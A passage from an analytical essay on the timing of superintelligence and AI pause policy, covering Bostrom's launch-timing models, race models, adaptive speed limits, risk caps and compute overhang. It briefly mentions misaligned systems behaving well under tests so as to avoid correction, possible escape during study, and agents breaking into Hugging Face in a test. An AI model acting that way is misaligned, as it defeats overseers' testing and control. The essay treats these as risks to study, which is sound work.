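The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it added just two years, the limit would be about 5%. A better quality of life would raise the limit. If each of the 60 years were twice as good as a year now, it would be about 67%.

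### How long to wait

In practice, people can also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before the launch.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Launching now gives people 700 more years of life on average. Waiting a year cuts the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years of expected life, and people also live through the year itself. But one person in 40 dies during the wait and misses the launch, which lowers the average by 17.5 years. Waiting is clearly better at first. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and those who die waiting miss a launch that was more likely to succeed. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%, because the gain and the loss from waiting another year are then equal, at about 28 years each.

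For the general rule, let m₀ be yearly mortality before launch and m₁ yearly mortality afterwards, and let the risk *P* fall continuously at rate *s*. Expected remaining life with a launch after *t* years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the length of life after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

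P = (m₀ − m₁)/(s + m₀)

The table applies this to a starting risk of 50%, with m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The second and third columns are calculated from the formula, and the last lists the waits given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for safety progress of 1%, 10% and 50% a year.

| Rate *s* | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 50% | Bostrom's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 69% | none | none |
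| 0.1 | 19% | about 9.5 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | about 4.8 years | 3.9 years |

The figures in the bottom row differ because Bostrom uses 50% a year to mean that half the risk has gone after one year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.69. With that rate, the formula also gives 3.9 years. He also mistakenly prints 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. A reader who re-ran the model got 31.4, and the formula gives the same result.

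The longest justified delays occur when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths during the delay, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. The length of a justified delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

The best launch date also depends on who is choosing. At *s* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch within about a month, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are better off. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to launch sooner.

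### Discounting and risk aversion

The 97% limit gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. The launch-or-never limit then falls from 97% to about 44%.

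Bostrom then supposes that life after launch would be twice as good, and adds risk aversion, so each extra year of life matters less to someone who already expects many. These are the waits he calculates for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | All years equal | 3% discount rate | Discounting, and later life twice as good | The same with risk aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
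| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom says that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That holds in the bottom two rows, where safety work goes reasonably well. But in the 1% row, an ordinary discount rate changes the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years, by which time about half the people now alive would have died. Doubling the assumed quality of life after superintelligence changes the answer back to launching now. So when safety progress is slow, the model gives little guidance unless people can agree on how good that life would be.

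The risk aversion in the last column is mild. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with the risk aversion he assumes would also refuse, but would accept if heads multiplied their remaining life, after discounting, by a little more than two and a half. He takes this level of risk aversion from health economists' estimates of how people value longer and shorter lives. Those estimates don't cover lives of 1,400 years or a gamble with everybody's life at once. Even with this risk aversion, someone facing 10% yearly progress launches at a risk of about 21%.

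### A short pause once the system exists

The scenarios so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn fastest just after the first superintelligent system existed, because they could study it and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, which begins once the system exists, the risk that launching it kills everyone falls at 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the rate drops to 5%. The risk at launch is then still about 26%.

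If people can also speed up the system's development, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In a scenario where the system would normally take ten years to build, with the same starting risk, the best launch date is 8.7 years earlier than the default. The best plan is then to build the system quickly and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei dismissed the 2023 pause for a similar reason.

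This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom finds plausible but has not measured. It also assumes the system is harmless until someone launches it. Companies already use models internally before selling them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a superintelligence could escape while researchers were studying it, much of the danger would begin as soon as it existed, and a pause would help only if it came earlier.

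Bostrom accepts that a real launch would probably be gradual and that systems just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous by spreading bioweapons or provoking a war. He treats this danger as a reason for a shorter pause. In the scenario above, if yearly mortality doubled once the system existed, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

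Medical progress would instead lengthen the best pause, because people who already expected to live a very long time would have much less reason to gamble on an early launch. If mortality fell before the launch to a level that gave a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

### Using tests to decide

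A date fixed in advance is a crude rule when nobody knows how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom also works out a policy that responds to evidence. The planner starts by treating seven possible risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

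At the first test, the planner's average estimate of the risk is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The planner keeps working until the estimate is low enough to launch. In the scenario where the system already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true starting risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in that scenario from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, with faster progress in the middle years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. The gains in expected utility are small, at most about 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and not very informative.

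His assumption that more dangerous systems fail tests more often may still be too optimistic. Kokotajlo worried that a capable misaligned system would behave well while people could still correct it. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, the planner would learn nothing from a pass, or it would even be a bad sign.

Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. The case for binding limits depends on much the same point.

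### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom doesn't claim that his calculations support any particular policy. In his models, a single planner can set the launch date, whereas real pauses come from companies, parliaments and treaties. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If nobody heeds campaigners' call for a pause and no disaster follows, their next warning will carry less weight. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI capabilities jump dangerously when development resumes.

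A pause could also shift work to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. A national security exemption could push it into military programmes, which would have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A treaty strict enough to prevent all this would need a powerful enforcement agency, which Bostrom fears could drift towards totalitarianism or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban.

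For these reasons he finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current leaders are only a few months ahead, and that it may be unclear who is leading. In his own models, the best pause is often longer than a year, so a company acting alone could seldom pause for long enough. He allows that rivals might agree to a longer halt, perhaps with government encouragement, and that the United States and China might jointly suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

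One reader replied that most of these harms come from pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would prevent most of them. This is a fair point about what to aim for, but people deciding whether to push for a pause don't know whether it will succeed, so they have to allow for failure too. Bostrom also concedes that even a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

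### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom also made a well-known argument for the opposite view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that an advanced civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount of value. But he argued that a utilitarian should still care most about safety, meaning the chance that humanity ever builds such a civilisation, rather than about advancing technology as fast as possible.

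Suppose a successful civilisation would flourish for a billion years. Delaying it by a year would lose about a billionth of its total value, while raising the chance of success by one percentage point would add a hundredth of that value in expectation. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years for that one point.

Such a long delay makes sense only if humanity survives it. Something else might cause extinction in the meantime, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. This kind of danger is a *state hazard*, which grows with the time spent at a given level of technology. The danger of launching superintelligence is a *step hazard*, which comes from moving to a new level.

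Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that maximises the chance that humanity both survives until the launch and survives the launch itself. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch equals the state hazard, which is the rate of extinction from other dangers. If the chance of a safe launch is growing by 1% a year and the state hazard is 0.1% a year, people should keep waiting.

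When the launch risk falls at rate *s* and the yearly state hazard is *h*, this condition becomes

P = h/(s + h)

This formula is almost the same as the earlier one, but it measures the yearly risk of waiting by the chance that humanity dies out rather than the chance that an individual dies. The table compares the two standards when AI risk falls at a rate of 0.1, starting from the 5% median in the survey that Bengio cites, Scott Alexander's 33%, and 50%. The person-affecting column assumes individual mortality of 2.5% a year, and the impersonal column assumes an illustrative 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

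| Starting risk | Wait on the person-affecting standard | Wait on the impersonal standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | none | about 16 years |
| 33% | about 5 years | about 35 years |
| 50% | about 9.5 years | about 39 years |

Two people could agree about the risk and the speed of safety research and still choose launch dates 16 to 30 years apart. Someone who counts only people alive today should launch when the risk falls to about 19%, while someone who also counts people who don't yet exist should wait until it falls to about 1%. Much of the apparent dispute over how dangerous AI is could therefore be about whether those future people should count.

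Few people hold either standard purely, and a small compromise between them has a large effect. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader calculated how the wait would change if people gave up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, it rose from 8 months to 11 years. They could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, down from 1,120. Waiting a few years past the date that is best for people now alive shortens their expected lifespan only slightly, so even modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait.

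### When slowing down lowers total risk

Slowing down always increases the time people spend exposed to state hazards. Suppose AI that can help design bioweapons, but can't yet help much to defend against them, brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The total risk is about 5% over five years and nearly 10% over ten. If the next step in AI development carries a 20% risk of extinction when taken after five years, waiting ten years would have to reduce that risk to about 16% to break even.

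Delaying a step reduces its hazard only if people use the time to make the step safer, for example through alignment research, better monitoring or an agreement between rivals. Otherwise, the pause just adds state hazard. Rushing doesn't avoid a step hazard either, so the argument that humanity should hurry through a dangerous period works only if a safer period follows.

Aschenbrenner had used a version of that argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 paper he later worked on with the economist Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to make weapons that could wipe it out but still too poor to spend much on protection. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive relatively more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period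 and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk for a while.

This is a reason to worry about a long economic slowdown, but a weaker reason to build superintelligence quickly. The argument relies on a society becoming rich and then having time to spend its wealth on safety. If recursive self-improvement speeds up AI development, the most dangerous step could arrive before that spending had much effect. A government could also slow frontier development while the rest of the economy kept growing, which is roughly what *AI 2040* proposes.

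### Higher incomes or longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asks when a society should keep using AI that raises growth but might cause human extinction. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run AI that carries the same extinction risk every year. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

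A worked example shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and does not improve health. People initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, and the planner cares only about the level at which consumption settles. Another year of AI brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1% of the value of life. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

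How soon that happens depends on the utility curve, which relates consumption to well-being. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. It is 1 for the logarithmic curve, and higher values mean a steeper decline. When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption can add only a limited amount of well-being.

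| Utility curve | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With a logarithmic curve, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in return for enormous wealth, but only a few per cent with the other curves. The growth rate and the yearly danger are the same in every row. Jones used the logarithmic curve for the first of two models in his lecture for Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series.

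Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model tolerates a much higher total risk when AI also reduces mortality. An extra dollar means little to someone who is already rich, but an extra year of healthy life may mean almost as much as the last one did. This also explains why Bostrom, who counts years of life, arrives at such high limits.

So income alone is a weak reason to run a large risk, unless people value extra wealth more than is assumed in the lower two rows. The strongest argument for speed is that people would live longer, which depends on whether AI would bring cures sooner.

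Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extended the model to consider whether to pause before using AI. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code behind one of his tables contained an error. The program had found the best answer near its starting point and missed a better one further away. The corrected version favoured a pause in some cases. Calculations like these can easily mislead, since few readers will check the code.

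### Objections to the calculations

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the launch-or-never rule therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill so many. Yet it seems better than the 97% chance of extinction to anyone who cares about later generations, because the survivors could rebuild.

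Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance. Some people, he added, object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The reader answered that the problem remains in the more elaborate models, since they also imply that launching at substantial risk is best. This seems right. Bostrom's distinctions may explain why the certain deaths seem worse, but they don't make the gamble any better.

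Another objection is that people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, mentioned that people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that love for children favours a later launch while love for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a different analysis, which he had put off and might never write. He regards the person-affecting standard as only one part of a sensible ethical view.

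The size of that part is disputed. One critic argued that earlier generations applying the same reasoning would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and might well have wiped out humanity. The critic added that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste and that any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. On the other side, a commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a plain question about human extinction did not consider it uniquely bad. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on people now alive than on distant generations. These observations suggest that most people care somewhat about the future of humanity, though much less than about their own families. On the reader's calculation above, even that might be enough to extend a wait of months to a decade.

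Other readers complained that the choice was too narrow. They said that biotechnology might lengthen lives without superintelligence, and that a bad launch might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The basic model omits servitude, and including it would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom does consider biotechnology. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, but he thinks progress on ageing has so far been slow.

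The mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier. Bostrom has long been one of his main influences, but in *Full speed ahead!* Häggström accuses him of protecting himself with a "deniability clause" that lets him publish a case for speed and, when challenged, say he was only exploring one moral standard. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which question he answers first, especially if a misaligned superintelligence may arrive before he gets to the other question. Bostrom had already warned that his paper doesn't by itself support any policy. He also admitted that people might well quote it carelessly and that he was no good at staying on message.

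Häggström had been just as uneasy about Bostrom's argument from the far future. In 2016 he worried that politicians might take literally the claim that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He therefore distrusts anyone who would settle such a matter by calculation, whatever the answer.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom told another critic that one can analyse the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice. That is true, but a government would have to settle both questions. A majority vote would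 also leave many people with a date for superintelligence that they had good reason to reject, because people with ten years to live have very different interests from people with sixty. People who don't yet exist would have no vote.

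## Models of limits under rivalry and uncertainty

Bostrom considers a single planner with no rivals. In practice, several companies each choose how fast to develop AI while watching the others, and rule-makers don't know how dangerous the systems are or how much safety research helps. Economists have modelled both the rivalry and the uncertainty, mostly in papers from 2026.

### Why a race goes faster than the racers want

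Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. A higher safety level slows the firm down. The fastest firm wins the prize unless its AI causes a disaster, in which case every firm gets nothing.

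Suppose two firms both know that one is 0.2 ahead, and each point of safety reduces speed by a point. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake with anything below 0.3. The follower will do so, because overtaking gives it almost a 30% chance of winning safely and staying behind gives it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, and the race then ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the follower valued a rival's win half as much as its own, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. Two firms that knew they were level and cared only about winning would cut safety to zero.

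That result is extreme because the firms choose once and can't respond to each other. In the model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), firms also choose once, dividing their resources between speed and safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports their finding that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

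Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much slower companies would go under a common rule. His model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the model, three companies each decide what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. At full speed, they spend half of their compute on this, the period lasts 18 months, and there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI during it.

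If one of three rival companies finishes a month later, the delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by about 2.5% more because a rival becomes likelier to win the prize. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the company only if it raises everyone's chance of survival by about 2.75%. But the company's own AI models account for only a third of the danger, so a month's delay by all three would have to raise the chance of survival by about 8.3% before any one of them would delay alone. If a rule delayed all three together, their odds of winning would not change, and a rise of 0.25% would be enough.

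| Who chooses the speed | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the table maximizes the companies' joint payoff. Gan leaves out customers' gains from AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

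The 69-month figure is hard to take literally, because in that case the companies spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research while compute doubles more than eleven times. Gan assumes that investors would keep buying chips throughout. He also sets the strength of the incentive to win the prize to match his assumption that racing companies spend half their compute on research, so the model can't measure how strong that incentive is. When he starts from a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but rivalry for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. Most of the rest arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others.

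One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule for all companies. Gan calculates that if one of the three almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint by all three would achieve. On these numbers, Bostrom's idea of a leading company spending its lead on extra precautions would help somewhat.

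In this model, safety requirements are also not enough without a speed limit. If every company raised safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, as the audits in the September accord might encourage, the companies would race harder in response, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety research and a common speed limit, the risk would be 4%.

Gan also finds that if every company published its capability research immediately, no company could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. He concedes that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign readers. The model also omits people who would use published methods to build weapons, because the only catastrophe it includes is loss of control.

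### When rivals hold back without a rule

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if both keep to the pace of safety research, and racing carries a constant annual chance of disaster. Once that chance exceeds 2%, both firms do better by keeping to the slower pace. They may still race, because a firm that is level with a racing rival makes nobody safer by pausing while the rival keeps pushing the frontier. A firm alone in front does reduce the danger by pausing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger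 is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

This gives some support to Huang and Zuckerberg, who think companies have reasons of their own to stop. The firms in the model care only about their own future profits. But both know how great the danger is. If one thought the risk was tiny, as many people in the industry do, it would presumably race, and the other would have little reason to hold back. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as capability can.

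Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's rival learns of an advance only at release, the firm can build up a lead before the rival responds, and the longer the rival takes to find out, the more tempting this is. Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the danger of secrecy, because they assume that a hidden model is harmless until release, and the Hugging Face break-in contradicts this. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms deciding when to stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to stop first.

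In the 2016 model, two firms abandoned safety because they knew neither was ahead. But firms in that model could not respond to what they learned. Openness helps restraint when a firm can see its rival speed up and respond in time.

### Limits while people are still learning

A regulator also has to decide how much use of a technology to allow before anyone knows how harmful it is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, while Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that it learns by adopting the technology. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, learning over time favours gradual adoption, while learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption.

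An invented example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being good, in which case full use is worth 10 units a year for 20 years, and a 10% chance of being bad, in which case full use does 300 units of permanent harm. A one-year trial at a tenth of the scale brings a tenth of one year's benefit or a tenth of the harm, and reveals which kind of technology it is.

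| Policy | Expected value if a year's wait also reveals the truth | Expected value if only use reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full use now | 150 | 150 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 171 | 141 |
| Small trial for a year, then decide | 169 | 169 |

Waiting is the best choice if the danger becomes clear with time alone, but the worst if it becomes clear only through use, because the regulator would then learn nothing during the year. The argument for early use also depends on small trials doing little harm. If even the trial could do the full 300 units of damage, its value would fall to 142, below that of full use now. Crawford's examples of seat belts and X-rays met that condition, but the hidden failures that Kokotajlo expects would not.

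*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either cares too little about harm to others or keeps too large a share of the gains. The regulator limits how far the company may scale up in each period and revises the limit as evidence arrives.

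This adaptive speed limit provably gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however strong its bias. The regulator doesn't need to set a minimum speed as well. A company goes slower than the limit only because it has had bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and the public benefits from that caution too.

Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would not later want to replace. This is useful because a company that expects a rule to change may behave differently to influence the change. A fixed compute threshold does not adapt in this way, although the House bill's yearly revision would make it partly adaptive.

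The proof doesn't show whether the first limit should be low. The regulator has to work out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself. That path presumably starts with a low limit if the regulator expects to learn by waiting, and a higher one if it expects to learn from use. The model also has only one company. With several, the race would resume if one of them ignored the limit.

### A cap on danger with a deadline on delay

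In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to pace American companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes each one and what someone would have to check to enforce it.

| Option | The project's example | What inspectors would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
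| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company classifies its compute |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | Researchers use models at least nine months old | Which model the researchers use |
| Cap on risk | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

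If their settings are fixed in advance, the first three options determine when each advance arrives, and the danger depends on how well safety research goes. A cap on risk instead keeps the danger below a set level, and the companies wait as long as that takes. The cap is by far the hardest option to enforce because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe.

A government that fears a foreign rival will also want to limit the delay to AI development. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies halted. Gan therefore asks whether a government can promise both to cap the danger each month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months.

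In his scenario, the cap limits each of three companies to a hazard of about 1.6% a month. Without safety research, the final and most capable model would have a hazard about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the companies spent all their compute on safety, each halving would take a little over 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the companies have 30 months.

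The 2.9 months depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months and one of the promises would fail. No rule can satisfy both promises if productivity is below 0.57 of what Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30). The real threshold is higher, because 0.57 assumes the companies spend all 30 months and all their compute on safety, leaving nothing to build the final model.

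One schedule keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. For the first year, all compute goes to safety research. Because compute quadruples in that year, the companies can then follow their original development path exactly, a year late, with an eighth of their compute instead of half. The remaining seven-eighths goes to safety until the final model arrives in month 30.

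At a productivity of 0.69, the total risk under this schedule is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes full productivity, so full speed would be even more dangerous at 0.69. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services overall, but they get no service at all for the first 30 months. It is hard to see how companies without customers would pay for the fourfold growth in compute that the plan relies on.

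Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the loss from the two promises. A regulator who could rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed could shorten the first phase to 7.5 months and leave 39% of compute for customers afterward. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The risk would again be 8%.

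#### Where the numbers come from

These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, of several inputs: the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the year of permissible delay. The project also judged that outside assessors, backed by a government cap, would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from that last judgment by treating such a regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The 0.57 is a fraction of that inferred productivity, so it also depends on the project's judgment.

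He reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, and that a lower risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged. But he gets that result by tightening the cap in proportion to the danger. If the regulator kept the original cap, how hard its job looked would depend largely on how dangerous one thinks AI is. With a 5% risk at full speed and safety research as productive as before, the final model's hazard would be only about twice the cap, and roughly three months of safety research would be enough.

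A monthly cap also allows more total risk than it appears to. If companies stayed exactly at Gan's cap for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%. In the project's example of 1% a month for each of three companies, it would be about 59%. The schedule with an 8% total risk is so much safer because its monthly risk stays far below the cap for most of the period. A limit on total risk would be a clearer promise to the public.

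#### Early or late, and at whose expense

In Gan's main scenario, pausing at the very start for twelve months of extra safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start lowers it further. Bostrom preferred to pause once the system exists, because he expected researchers to learn most then. If Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best starting point moves to just after month nine. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones.

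If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds state hazard, the danger that builds up over time. In that case, compute floors raise the risk by about 5 percentage points. A lag on research models raises it by about 17, because the lag slows development most at the end, when models are most dangerous.

A government could also require more safety research without slowing capability progress, by redirecting compute from serving customers. Gan estimates that doing this early would reduce the services customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5%, and would cut a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. People who object only to delay could accept such a rule, although it would still be a binding limit on what companies do with their chips.

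### Compute overhang

Bostrom warned that capabilities could jump when a pause ends, a problem usually called compute overhang. Chips keep arriving during the pause, so companies resume development with far more compute than before.

The jump could be large. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, companies that resume with their usual share of compute would need about 11 months to make the progress that would otherwise have taken 18. After a five-year pause, they would need about one month, a pace almost nobody would consider safe.

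In Gan's model, however, the jump can reduce the risk. Gan assumes that the step hazard of an advance doesn't depend on its speed, so a company that uses its extra compute to hurry through the most dangerous levels lowers its state hazard without raising its step hazard. Even if researchers learned nothing during a 12-month pause at the start, the total risk would fall by almost 5 percentage points. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the total risk, because the companies would be operating an already dangerous model while they waited.

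People who worry about overhang would reject an assumption that this reply depends on. They think a fast advance is more dangerous than a slow one, since it leaves testers, lawmakers and rival governments less time to react. Gan acknowledges that if the danger of an advance rose steeply enough with its speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

A more practical reply is that a pause doesn't have to end all at once. In the schedule with an 8% risk, companies resume at their original speed and use the extra chips for safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would also prevent a jump, because it caps how far a company may advance in each period, however many chips it owns. The AI 2040 plan's controls on chips and data centres have the same aim. All three require an authority that still has power over the companies when the pause ends. If the pause ends because enforcement has failed,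 nothing stops companies from using their stored chips all at once.

The size of the overhang also depends on how many chips companies buy during the pause. Gan assumes that they keep buying as before. If investors expected a long pause, companies might well buy fewer chips, unless the profit from serving customers was enough alone to justify the purchases.

### How long a verified pause could last

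Limits in one country can raise the worldwide risk when a rival abroad keeps going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a rival country that is six months behind and racing, which brings the worldwide risk to 80% when the leading country goes at full speed. If the leader adopts a cap on risk, the danger from its own companies falls, but the worldwide risk rises to 97%. If it instead adopts a lag on research models, the worldwide risk rises to 87%. Both limits slow the leader late in the takeoff period, so the less careful follower catches up while its own models are highly dangerous. Compute floors that give 25% of compute to safety and leave 5% for capability research lower the worldwide risk to 41%, because they spread the delay over the whole period.

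If both countries pause for a year and continue safety research, the risk falls to 27%, and longer pauses lower it further in the model's main version. Each government then has to trust that the other isn't secretly continuing development. That trust depends on how long a cheat would need to catch up, because the other side has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

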